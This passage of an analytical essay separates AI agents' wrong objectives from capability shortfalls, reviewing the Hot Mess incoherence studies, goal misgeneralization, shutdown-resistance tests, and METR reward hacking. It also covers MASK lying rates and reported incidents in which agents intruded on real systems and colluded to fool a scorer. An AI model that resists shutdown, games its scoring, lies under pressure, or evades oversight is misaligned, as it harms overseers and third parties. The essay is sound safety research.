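| Her own | Her own | 60 | 10 | 130 |
| The hospital's | Her own | 84 | 4 | 112 |
| Either | Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Correcting her priorities first gives a goal part of 18 and a capability part of 112. Correcting her readings first gives a capability part of 130 and a goal part of zero, because someone who makes no errors doesn't have to choose between kinds of error. In the clinic, by contrast, true beliefs made the agent's objective matter more.

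### Judges who rank defendants wrongly

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks whether decision-makers correctly use the information available to them, without assuming a particular form for their private information. One application examines New York City judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial based partly on who they predict will fail to appear in court. A judge who detains a defendant with a low predicted risk may have made a mistake, but she may also be unusually strict or have noticed something in court that isn't in the records.

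The test requires two additions. The first is an exclusion restriction, which assumes that some recorded characteristics affect the judge's prediction but not how much she minds each kind of error. For example, a researcher might allow her to be harsher towards one race, but assume that she cares about past missed court dates only as evidence of whether a defendant will miss another. The second is a limit on how many detained defendants would have failed to appear, because nobody can observe this.

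Under the exclusion restriction, defendants of the same race face the same threshold. If the judge predicts correctly, everyone she releases has a risk at or below it, and everyone she detains has a risk at or above it. The same holds for the average risk of any group she releases or detains, whatever private information she has, so no released group should fail to appear more often than a detained group of the same race would have.

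Comparable defendants who came before other judges supply the limit. Suppose a strict judge releases 60% of defendants with a clean record and 10% of those fail to appear, which is 6% of the whole group. A lenient judge releases 90% of similar defendants and 12% of those fail to appear, or 10.8% of the group. Even if everyone the lenient judge detained would have failed to appear, the total could not exceed 20.8%. Among the 40% whom the strict judge detained, the rate is therefore at most

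(0.208 − 0.06) / 0.4 = 37%

If the judge releases defendants of the same race despite their past missed court dates, and 45% of them fail to appear, she has ranked the two groups wrongly, so no level of strictness could justify both decisions.

In a 2022 draft, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes of this kind between 2008 and 2013. Their beliefs responded too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants. Replacing these judges' decisions with an algorithm's only for defendants at those two extremes did at least as well as the judges by the draft's measure of social welfare. Replacing all of their decisions could do better or worse, depending on the relative weight of detention and missed court dates in that measure.

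If the exclusion restriction is false, the test can mistake a preference for an error. A judge might detain people with clean records more readily because of something else she cares about, such as the risk of a new crime. Rambachan suggests repeating the test with different restrictions to see how flexible the judge's preferences would have to be to explain her decisions. The draft also derives a minimum loss from the mistakes, but measures it by the judge's own preferences. Like the clinic agent's shortfall of 30 in discounts, that loss is on a different scale from the principal's loss.

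### What an evaluator could do with an AI agent

Much of the difficulty in these two studies comes from using past records. No two radiologists in the veterans' data read the same case, and nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. An evaluator can give several AI agents identical cases, run each agent many times, and use simulated cases in which she knows the result of every option. She would not need random assignment, and she could count the false alarms missing from the radiologists' records.

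She could also test for mistakes without knowing the agent's objective. Suppose she offers the clinic's agent pairs of contracts with the same supplier, product and discount that differ only in the seller's record of having stock. The agent repeatedly accepts contracts that sellers fill 60% of the time and refuses ones that they fill 95% of the time. A discount-seeker and a loyal agent would both do better with the second kind, so the agent has a capability shortfall whichever it is. This conclusion relies on an exclusion restriction that the agent doesn't care about the stock record for its own sake. The test also doesn't show whether correcting the mistake would help the clinic. Correcting the error about Z's stock, for example, made things worse.

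Chan and colleagues point out that seeing how one radiologist decides under different weights for each kind of error would reveal more about her skill. With an AI agent, the evaluator could simply say that a missed case is now twice as bad and run the same X-rays again. But the calculation works only if the agent adopts the new weights and reads the X-rays as carefully as before. If its decisions don't change, it may have ignored the instruction, or its readings may be so clear-cut that the new weights make no difference.

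Agents that learn while they work are harder to assess because their errors change during the observation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how to infer the reward such an agent is pursuing. It considers learners whose average shortfall disappears over time and learners that gradually settle into a policy where better actions are more likely. It proves guarantees for some inference methods and proves that none is possible for others. The paper is about human learners, but the mathematics could also apply to an AI agent that improves with experience. The clinic's agent never orders from Z, so if it learned only from its own orders, it would never find out that Z has stock and would not satisfy either assumption.

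## Bias and variance as stand-ins for the two causes

An evaluator who gives an AI agent the same case many times can see whether it makes the same error each time. Statisticians have a standard way to separate consistent errors from scattered ones. Suppose the clinic needs 100 boxes of gloves, and its agent, given the same form four times, orders 104, 104, 112 and 112. Its errors are 4, 4, 12 and 12, and the average of their squares is 80.

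The agent orders 108 boxes on average, which is 8 too many. This consistent part of the error is the bias. The variance measures the scatter, as the average squared distance of the orders from their own average. Every order is 4 boxes away from 108, so the variance is 16. Bias squared and variance always add up to the average squared error:

error = bias² + variance

80 = 64 + 16

Bias could stand in for goal divergence, and variance for capability shortfall, if an agent with the wrong objective erred in the same direction every time and one that was merely unreliable erred in all directions. An evaluator who knew the right answer could then divide the principal's loss between the two causes without knowing the agent's goals or beliefs.

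### From a survey to repeated runs

The machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a "hot mess theory of intelligence", which says that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He thought that common fears about superintelligent AI assume it will pursue one goal relentlessly, whereas people are clever and constantly undermine themselves. He added in a footnote that a superintelligent AI's errors will be mostly bias if the fears are right, because it will reliably pursue a goal other than the intended one, and mostly variance if the hot mess theory is right.

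Sohl-Dickstein's evidence was a small survey of people he knew, which he called a pilot experiment. Some of them listed 60 machine learning models, animals, well-known humans and institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, which included how well a single fixed goal explained each entity's behaviour. Within each category, the raters judged the smarter entities less coherent. But they disagreed widely about coherence, and he conceded that clever creatures may only look incoherent because people don't understand their plans.

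Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. (Sohl-Dickstein is one of the colleagues.) They treat bias as the sign of a model that consistently produces an unwanted outcome, as a model with a misaligned goal would, and variance as the sign of incoherence. Their measure is variance's share of the error:

error-incoherence = variance / error

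It is 0 if the error is the same on every run and 1 if the errors cancel out on average. For the glove orders it is 16/80, or 0.2.

In textbooks, the variance usually comes from training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead run one fixed model repeatedly, so the variance comes from randomness in how it generates answers and, on some tasks, from changes to the sample questions in its prompt.

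### The tasks and models

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. These were leading reasoning models when the research took place in summer 2025, but much more capable models have since replaced them.

Two of the tasks were multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (exam-style questions on 57 subjects). Each model answered every question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of sample questions. To average the answers, Hägele and colleagues write each one as a list of numbers, using either a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, or the probabilities the model gives to the options. The models also made 30 attempts at each of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where automatic tests check whether a repair to real software works. The models answered safety questions 30 times each as well, such as whether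 they would accept a change to their objectives.

A separate experiment used small transformers, the type of network behind language models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Hägele and colleagues trained them to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. They tested whether a model learns where to go before it learns to get there reliably. The models generated their steps without randomness, so the variance here is across starting points rather than repeated runs.

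### Longer reasoning, larger models and averaged answers

The most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning, the number of actions or the number of optimiser steps, on every task and for every model. When Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same GPQA question, accuracy hardly differed, but the errors in the longer attempts were much more incoherent. By contrast, raising the reasoning budget in a model's settings improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

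The effect of model size on incoherence depended on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters reasoned about them. As models got larger, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions than on the easy ones. Larger models' errors were therefore less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest. Incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions also rose with size in Gemma 3 models, but not in Llama 3 models. Among the imitation optimisers, bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased.

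Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 o4-mini answers to the same GPQA question, a method known as ensembling. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. In the glove example, averaging four independent orders would cut the variance from 16 to 4 and the error from 80 to 68. Error-incoherence would fall from 0.2 to about 0.06, but the clinic would still get 8 boxes too many on average. Ensembling is also impractical for actions that nobody can undo.

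### Two sources of bias

Hägele and colleagues also divide the bias itself:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

Here bias_mesa is the average deviation of the model's behaviour from its training objective, and bias_spec is the deviation of that objective from the one its developers intended. The researchers believe bias_spec was negligible in their tasks. They worry that it will dominate where developers specify the objective badly, because greater capability reduces variance and bias_mesa but does not change the training objective. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

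This division is useful because developers usually know what they trained a model to do, whereas they can only infer what it now wants. But squaring the bias brings back an interaction term. Suppose training rewarded the glove agent for ordering 110 boxes. Then bias_spec is 10 and bias_mesa is −2, and

64 = 100 + 4 − 40

The −40 belongs to neither source.

bias_mesa does not correspond to the capability part either. Suppose a developer trained the clinic's original agent to seek discounts. The best supplier by the training objective is Z, so bias_spec covers the difference between W and Z, a loss of 80 points for the clinic, and bias_mesa covers the difference between Z and Y, a gain of 35. This is the same split that correcting beliefs first gives. But if the developer trained the agent on the clinic's own values and it came to want discounts anyway, bias_spec is zero and bias_mesa covers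 all 45 points. The two agents would be identical except for how they came to want discounts.

### Consistent errors without a wrong goal

A model can also make the same error every time because it lacks the ability to do better. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a critical blog post, makes this objection to the experiment with imitation optimisers. A small model in that experiment has a large bias, but this is no reason to think it has a different goal, since it had seen only one objective and was bad at pursuing it. Hägele and colleagues took the fall in bias with size as a sign that models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to act coherently over many steps, but it may therefore show only that larger models are more skilled.

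The post distinguishes bias due to a lack of ability from bias due to a lack of "propensity". Sohl-Dickstein replied that he found this confusing, since a lack of ability could itself cause a propensity to behave in a certain way, and asked whether the critic meant intention. His question about the wording is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection. A lack of ability and a wrong objective can produce the same bias, yet a developer would fix them differently.

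Variance is an imperfect sign of incoherence too. A commenter on the post pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to randomise, so a perfect player could appear incoherent. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, give two other causes of variance that don't involve incoherence. A question may be ambiguous, so the model reads it differently on different runs, or the model may be indifferent between the answers but have to choose one.

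They therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. They put each question to a model 20 times and had another model group the answers into incompatible positions. With p_k as the share of answers in group k, their measure of incoherence is the entropy

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

which is 0 if all the answers are compatible and about 0.69 if they divide evenly between two positions. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 0.06. The score was higher by between 0.10 and 0.85 for models that researchers had trained further on narrow data, such as insecure computer code. Graham and colleagues conclude that ambiguity or indifference may explain part of the incoherence that other researchers have reported in leading models. They don't claim that those models are coherent, because they designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions.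 It also used short questions, so it doesn't tell us much about long tasks, where Hägele and colleagues found the most incoherence.

Another commenter on the critical post defended the link between bias and goals, arguing that an AI that is very good at achieving its goal can work out the best action and has little reason to act at random. So if a very capable model's errors vary from run to run, this is some evidence that it is not competently pursuing the wrong goal. The argument seems right, but a consistent error is only weak evidence of a wrong goal, because consistent ignorance can produce it as well.

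### A large share of a small error

The critical post's simplest objection is that error-incoherence is only a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1, but the score would not show whether the model could cause harm. A broken model that always gave the same wrong answer would score 0.

For tests that a program passes or fails, the ratio has a simple meaning. If a model passes a test on a share q of its runs, then

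error = 1 − q

bias² = (1 − q)²

variance = q(1 − q)

so error-incoherence is simply q. Over many tests, it is the chance that a second attempt would pass a test that the first attempt failed. A model that improves can therefore score as more incoherent. Suppose it always passes every test except two:

| Pass rates on the two tests | Average failures per run | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 50% | 1.5 | 0.17 |
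| 50% and 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90% and 90% | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Improvement can also lower error-incoherence. If the first model learned to pass the second test every time but still never passed the first, its error-incoherence would fall to zero. Multiple-choice questions behave similarly, though the score there also depends on how the wrong answers are spread. This may explain the results on model size. Larger models may go from never being right to sometimes being right on hard questions, and from usually being right to always being right on easy ones. Their errors would then become more incoherent on hard questions and less incoherent on easy ones, without any change in the models' goals.

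Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the raw data of Hägele and colleagues and found the opposite trend on most conventional measures of consistency, with larger models more consistent. The critical post similarly argues that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the original experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance of results depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings, his survey and the imitation optimisers. The third setting, which used real language models, gave mixed results, so there isn't much support for a general trend in either direction.

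He held that it would be much better for a model's remaining error to be nearly all variance, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would then change between runs and over time. He also rejected the argument that AI companies are already working hard to build coherent optimisers. In his view, they are working to reduce the total error and put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance.

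In the post, the critic also accuses the paper of ignoring deceptive schemers, AI systems that behave well under observation so that they can pursue other aims later. Sohl-Dickstein thought a schemer would clearly count as bias, because it consistently achieves an outcome that people don't want. Replying to another commenter, the critic argued that a schemer could look friendly but incoherent while researchers were measuring it. The critic's view seems better, because the measure covers only what a model does in the tests, and a schemer would behave well in those.

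### Hard questions and long answers

Reasoning length is also hard to separate from difficulty. A model reasons for longer when a question is hard, so its errors might be more scattered because of the question rather than the long reasoning. Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question to control for this. But on a question with four options, a short plausible argument may lead to only one or two of them, while a long one could lead to any. Longer attempts would then scatter more because of the question, whichever model was answering, and this would tell us little about what reasoning does to a model's aims. The same pattern appeared in SWE-bench, which has no list of options, although a long series of edits can also go wrong in more ways than a short one.

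Models obviously make more mistakes on harder tasks, but this doesn't necessarily raise variance's share of the error. If a model misunderstood every hard question in the same way each time, the extra mistakes would all be bias. The finding that the errors were scattered is therefore informative, although some readers thought it trivial. It is useful to anyone deciding whether to run a model several times and compare the answers.

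### What the revisions changed

One of the paper's authors agreed with critics that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, which he said they had put together much more hastily than the paper.

The revisions mostly narrow the claims. In the abstract that ICLR lists for *The Hot Mess of AI*, models become more incoherent as they reason for longer, while in the revised blog post only their errors become more incoherent. The results, once described as "evidence" about future failures, are now "a piece of evidence". Hägele and colleagues also added a paragraph on the method's limitations, since it needs a well-defined right answer and so can't establish much about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. They kept their main conclusion that future AI failures may look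 more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for.

### An agent that always buys from Y

Suppose the clinic manager gives her agent the same order 30 times and it buys from Y every time. The variance is zero, so the whole error is bias, whether the agent is the discount-seeker, the loyal agent with false beliefs or the brand-lover. Bias therefore doesn't imply that an agent is pursuing a wrong goal, since the loyal agent has the clinic's objective.

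The measure can also mislead her when the orders vary. Suppose a discount-seeker wrongly believes on half of its runs that Z is out of stock, and knows the truth on the other half. It buys from Y and Z equally often, and the clinic loses 62.5 points on average. If we write each order as a list of ones and zeros for W, X, Y and Z, the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the agent's average answer is (0, 0, ½, ½). This gives

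bias² = 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5

variance = ¼ + ¼ = 0.5

error-incoherence = 0.5 / 2 = 0.25

An accurate stock list would remove all the variance. The agent would then always buy from Z, and the clinic's loss would rise to 80. The squared error would still be 2, because it counts all wrong suppliers equally, whatever they cost the clinic.

An agent that picks suppliers at random has an error-incoherence of 0.5 rather than 1, even though it fits no stable objective. Its average answer is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so bias² and variance are both 0.75, and half of its error counts as bias although it has no consistent preference for any supplier.

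## Tests that tell mistakes from wrong objectives in trained systems

The discount-seeker, the loyal agent and the brand-lover all buy from Y, but they would stop agreeing if the clinic manager could correct one component in each of them and leave the rest alone. She could send them the accurate report on the suppliers, as before, or she could give them the clinic's objective instead. Their next orders would be as follows, with the value to the clinic in brackets:

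| Agent | Given true beliefs | Given the clinic's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Discount-seeker | Z (20) | X (70) |
| Loyal agent | W (100) | Y (55) |
| Brand-lover | Y (55) | W (100) |

Either correction separates the three agents, but she has to be sure which correction she has made. An agent that still buys from Y after learning the truth has the wrong objective, while one that still buys from Y after receiving the clinic's objective has false beliefs. A discount-seeker that didn't believe her report would also keep buying from Y, and she would mistake it for the brand-lover.

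Nobody can make these corrections cleanly in a trained network, and the first column also holds only if new information doesn't change the agent's objective. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as moving the agent to a setting where two objectives require different actions, or rewording its instructions. Each substitute rules out some explanations of a failure but not others.

### A coin in the wrong place

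Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in other places, the trained agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

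They call this goal misgeneralization. The agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. In a capability failure, by contrast, it would die or get stuck. To make the difference exact, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum runs over the objectives R that an agent might be pursuing. It weights the probability of the path under each objective by η, the objective's prior plausibility. The second sum does the same for "devices" d, which are fixed rules of behaviour with no objective. A policy counts as goal misgeneralization if its reward is low and p_agt is higher than p_dev on average.

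Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a small grid where any open square could be the goal. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that a policy was goal-directed when it always went to the place where the goal had been in training. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so for CoinRun they relied on watching the agent's behaviour.

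This excludes a general loss of skill, because an agent that had forgotten how to play could not have reached the end, but it does not exclude a false belief. The agent might want the coin and assume that coins are at the end of levels. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent might not recognise the coin in an unfamiliar position. In their small grid, an agent that wanted the old square and one that wrongly thought the goal was still there would take the same path and get the same score. By the definitions used for the clinic, the second agent has a capability shortfall. The formula is good for distinguishing aimed behaviour from aimless behaviour, which is slightly different from distinguishing wrong objectives from false beliefs.

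Another of their games has the same ambiguity. The agent earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need before opening the last chest. It may have come to value keys, or it may still have expected them to run out.

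A further experiment with CoinRun narrows the candidates a little. The agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, and whether the coin was present made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right all 114 times it got there, so its moves fit "go right" better than "go to the wall". Someone who had inferred the agent's objective from the critic would therefore have predicted its behaviour wrongly. The agent could still have been seeking the coin and mistakenly expecting to find it further right.

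Whether an objective is wrong also depends on what the developers intended. In a maze experiment, an agent that had learned to go to a yellow line was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its objective was wrong if the developers wanted it to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things, and its training did not distinguish between these goals.

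Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, repeated the experiment and confirmed the original failure. It also found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But more varied training could teach an agent either to want the coin or to look for it in the right place, so the improvement doesn't show what caused the original failure.

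### Errors that fit the agent's own map

An evaluator could settle some of these cases if she could see where the agent thought the goal was. Arghal and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received the whole grid as text, including its own position, the walls and a goal square, and moved one step at a time. It made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

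The agent chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It made no errors on open floors, but only 66.6% of its moves were optimal in mazes. A capability shortfall would produce errors that increase with difficulty, but less effort on long tasks could produce the same pattern. The goal-directedness score therefore uses separate subtasks to estimate ability.

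Arghal and colleagues also rotated the grids, reflected them, or swapped the start and the goal, which kept the difficulty the same. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. This excludes a simple habit like "go right", because a model with that habit would do well on some grids and badly on their mirror images.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. That would be a small divergence in its objective. But the association could equally be a belief that the key will be useful, and we can't tell which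 it is from the model's moves.

Arghal and colleagues then looked for the model's beliefs directly by training a probe, a small separate network, to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The probe classified about 70% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was less accurate for walls. The researchers used its predictions to draw the map that the model seemed to have encoded, then calculated the best moves on that map.

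On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The share was 88.4% on grids with few obstacles and 37.4% in mazes. In these errors, the model looks like the clinic's loyal agent, which pursues the right goal but is misinformed. The remaining errors might come from weak planning, from pursuing another goal such as the key, or from a badly decoded map.

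The 57.9% is best treated as a rough figure. With only four possible directions, a wrong move will sometimes be right on an inaccurate map by luck. The model's moves also fit the real grid better than they fit the decoded map, so the model evidently had information that the probe missed, and some of the map's errors may come from the probe. Arghal and colleagues got a closer fit by allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal, but that also gives any move more chances to count as right.

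The evidence is weakest on whether the map guides the model's moves. If it does, changing the map should change the moves. But changing the activity at a single layer, at the positions where the probe had read the map, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers intervened on every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the model's answer. The probe may have found a trace of the model's information about the grid without finding the representation that determined its moves.

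### Making the instructions clearer

A language model gets its task from text, so a tester can also change the text about the principal's priorities. This approach became important in a dispute about shutdown. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a series of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 did so frequently, sometimes even after it was told to allow the shutdown. One possible explanation was self-preservation.

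Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* re-examines this with a similar set-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to keep requesting maths problems and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the model down, so a model that complied could never submit its answers. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, and they ran each version 1,000 times.

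| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown notice appears | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the notice comes after the answers are in | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. The lower figures overstate the resistance, because the strict definition counts a model as resisting if it paused to save its work. Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands because it believed this was how to accept a shutdown, so the clearer instructions also included one to keep requesting problems.

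These results rule out a self-preservation drive strong enough to override clear instructions in this setting. Google DeepMind attributes the original behaviour to ambiguity, since the user had asked for two incompatible things. Palisade had also tried clearer wording, but some resistance remained. Google DeepMind confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own, and accepts that a mild preference for survival could still exist.

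There is another possible explanation besides ambiguity. A commenter on the post argued that the models resisted shutdown because they recognised it would get in the way of their goal, and that they did so until an explicit order outweighed that reason. Developers can't write an order in advance against every harmful action that would help a model reach its goal. One of the researchers replied that resisting shutdown to finish one task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment was evidence only of the first. The commenter thought this distinction wasn't very reassuring, because the same reasoning would lead to resistance in many other tasks.

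The commenter has a point about the clarified instructions, because they specify what to do. A discount-seeker that obeyed direct orders would buy from W if the manager told it to, and she would not learn what it would buy without the order. The last row of the table is better evidence, because the model there had only the original instructions and nothing left to finish, but a model that valued its own survival would still have had a reason to resist.

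Gemini's reasoning also contained another kind of error, doubt about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle. This appeared in a third of the non-compliant runs without a prior instruction about shutdown, and in 89% of the smaller number of non-compliant runs with an instruction to comply. If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, a tester using any of these methods learns only how it behaves during tests.

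### Asking the model what it knows

For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave o3 programming tasks with automatic scoring. One task was to write a fast program for a calculation. o3's program instead found the answer that the scoring software had already worked out and returned it. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Clearer instructions made almost no difference to how often o3 took such shortcuts.

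On another task, METR added various instructions, such as telling the model to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat. The model still planned to cheat in most runs, including 14 of the 20 in which the prompt presented the task as helping scientists whose research had real consequences.

Ignorance was a reasonable explanation for older cases of reward hacking, such as the agent that drove a boat in circles to collect points and knew nothing of what its designers wanted. It doesn't explain the program that copied its answer nearly as well. Because the model's "no" came after the plan, it shows only that o3 could recognise the problem when asked, and not that it had considered the problem beforehand. But the explicit instructions came before the plan, and they also failed. Together, the two results make it hard to attribute these runs to a misunderstanding of the user's wishes.

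Several explanations of o3's behavior remain possible. Training may have given it the objective of scoring highly, or it may have seen the tasks as a kind of game in which loopholes were fair, which METR considers possible. METR also thinks the model could probably tell that the high-stakes version was contrived. On some tasks, o3 reliably said that its actions did fit the user's intentions. In one, the agents often tried to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted this as reward hacking, though the agents were plainly mistaken about the file. In another task, the agents used forbidden operations, and METR couldn't tell whether they were cheating or had forgotten the rule.

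Even when a model knows its plan is wrong, goal divergence may not explain the whole loss. Suppose a model would rather solve a problem honestly but cheats when it can't. A more capable model with the same objective would solve the problem, and an equally capable model that cared about honesty would admit failure. Either change would stop the cheating, so the loss depends on both the model's limited ability and its objective. METR found cheating over 43 times as common on one set of tasks as on another. It suggests that the reasons may include the tasks' greater difficulty and the model being able to see the scoring code.

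*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison between knowledge and behaviour more systematic. It defines inaccuracy as having a false belief, and lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief to get someone else to accept it. Benchmarks that compare a model's answers with the truth can't separate the two, so a model that learns more facts will appear more honest even if it lies just as readily.

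Their method needs two statements from the model. A "pressure prompt" puts it in a situation where a falsehood would be useful, such as drafting a press statement. They also ask a neutral question about the same fact three times, adding indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Another model then converts each answer into a definite claim so that a program can compare them. Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do answers from a model with no consistent belief.

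Suppose the clinic asked its original agent whether W delivers on time. W does, but the agent believes otherwise. If the agent reports that belief, it is honest but wrong. If it says that W is punctual because it thinks the clinic would like to hear that, it is lying, even though its answer is true. The two faults then cancel in the answer, as they partly do in the agent's purchases.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 such cases. Among the ten models whose rates they list, all since replaced by their developers, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

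A lie on this test rules out ignorance as long as the model still believes its answer to the neutral question when it is under pressure. Ren and colleagues tried to ensure this by avoiding prompts that claimed new evidence, since those might change the belief. Their automated comparison agreed with human labels in only 86.4% of a sample of 150 cases, so some of the answers counted as lies will be misreadings.

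The test doesn't show whose objective the model was serving. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure. In one, the model only has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and in another, someone asks it for disinformation. A model that complies has diverged from the interests of whoever reads the result, and perhaps from its developer's, but it may be doing exactly what the writer of the prompt wants.

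### Agents that entered real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that their agents had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The agents' recorded reasoning gives some evidence about what they believed and what they were trying to do, although the incidents were not designed as experiments.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers six runs by three models. Each model had to find secret information on another machine. According to the prompt, the setting was a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that provided the tests. The models therefore had good reason to think whatever they found was part of the exercise.

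What each model did when it saw signs to the contrary resembles the manager's test of telling an agent the truth:

- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its next step would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that the setting was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, and never reconsidered.
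- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and did not stop in any of them.

Anthropic concludes that no model was pursuing a goal of its own, and that most of the runs involved a false belief about the setting. This explanation fits the research model best because, like the loyal agent, that model changed course when it had the facts, although Anthropic says it should have stopped sooner. A false belief that the system was simulated can't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 continued because it assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but in its fuller account Anthropic reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs. In the other two, the model may have made the same assumption without writing it down, or it may have cared more about completing the task than about the harm.

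In the Mythos 5 run, the model's belief was false, so correcting it might have stopped the attack. But the model first reached the right answer, then abandoned it for one that let it continue the task. If its objective of completing the task influenced that change, a calculation that corrects beliefs while holding the objective fixed would count the resulting loss as a capability shortfall. But the objective would have helped cause the mistake, and might soon produce another convenient one. One run is too little evidence to establish that influence. Anthropic also warns against drawing firm conclusions from a comparison of the three models, because the incidents weren't a controlled experiment.

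The OpenAI agents' main false belief was about how OpenAI would score them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

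The agents' instructions allowed only one method for each task and said that any other would fail. Many tasks couldn't be done by that method, and agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon had a way to produce the right answers, but they thought an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. But OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

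If they had known the truth about the scorer but had the same aim, they would therefore probably have left Hugging Face alone and cheated more simply. OpenAI would have avoided the attack but received misleading test results. If they had instead kept their false belief but wanted to follow their instructions, they would have had no reason to fool a scorer and would have failed the impossible tasks. The false belief helps explain why the cheating led to an attack, but not why they cheated.

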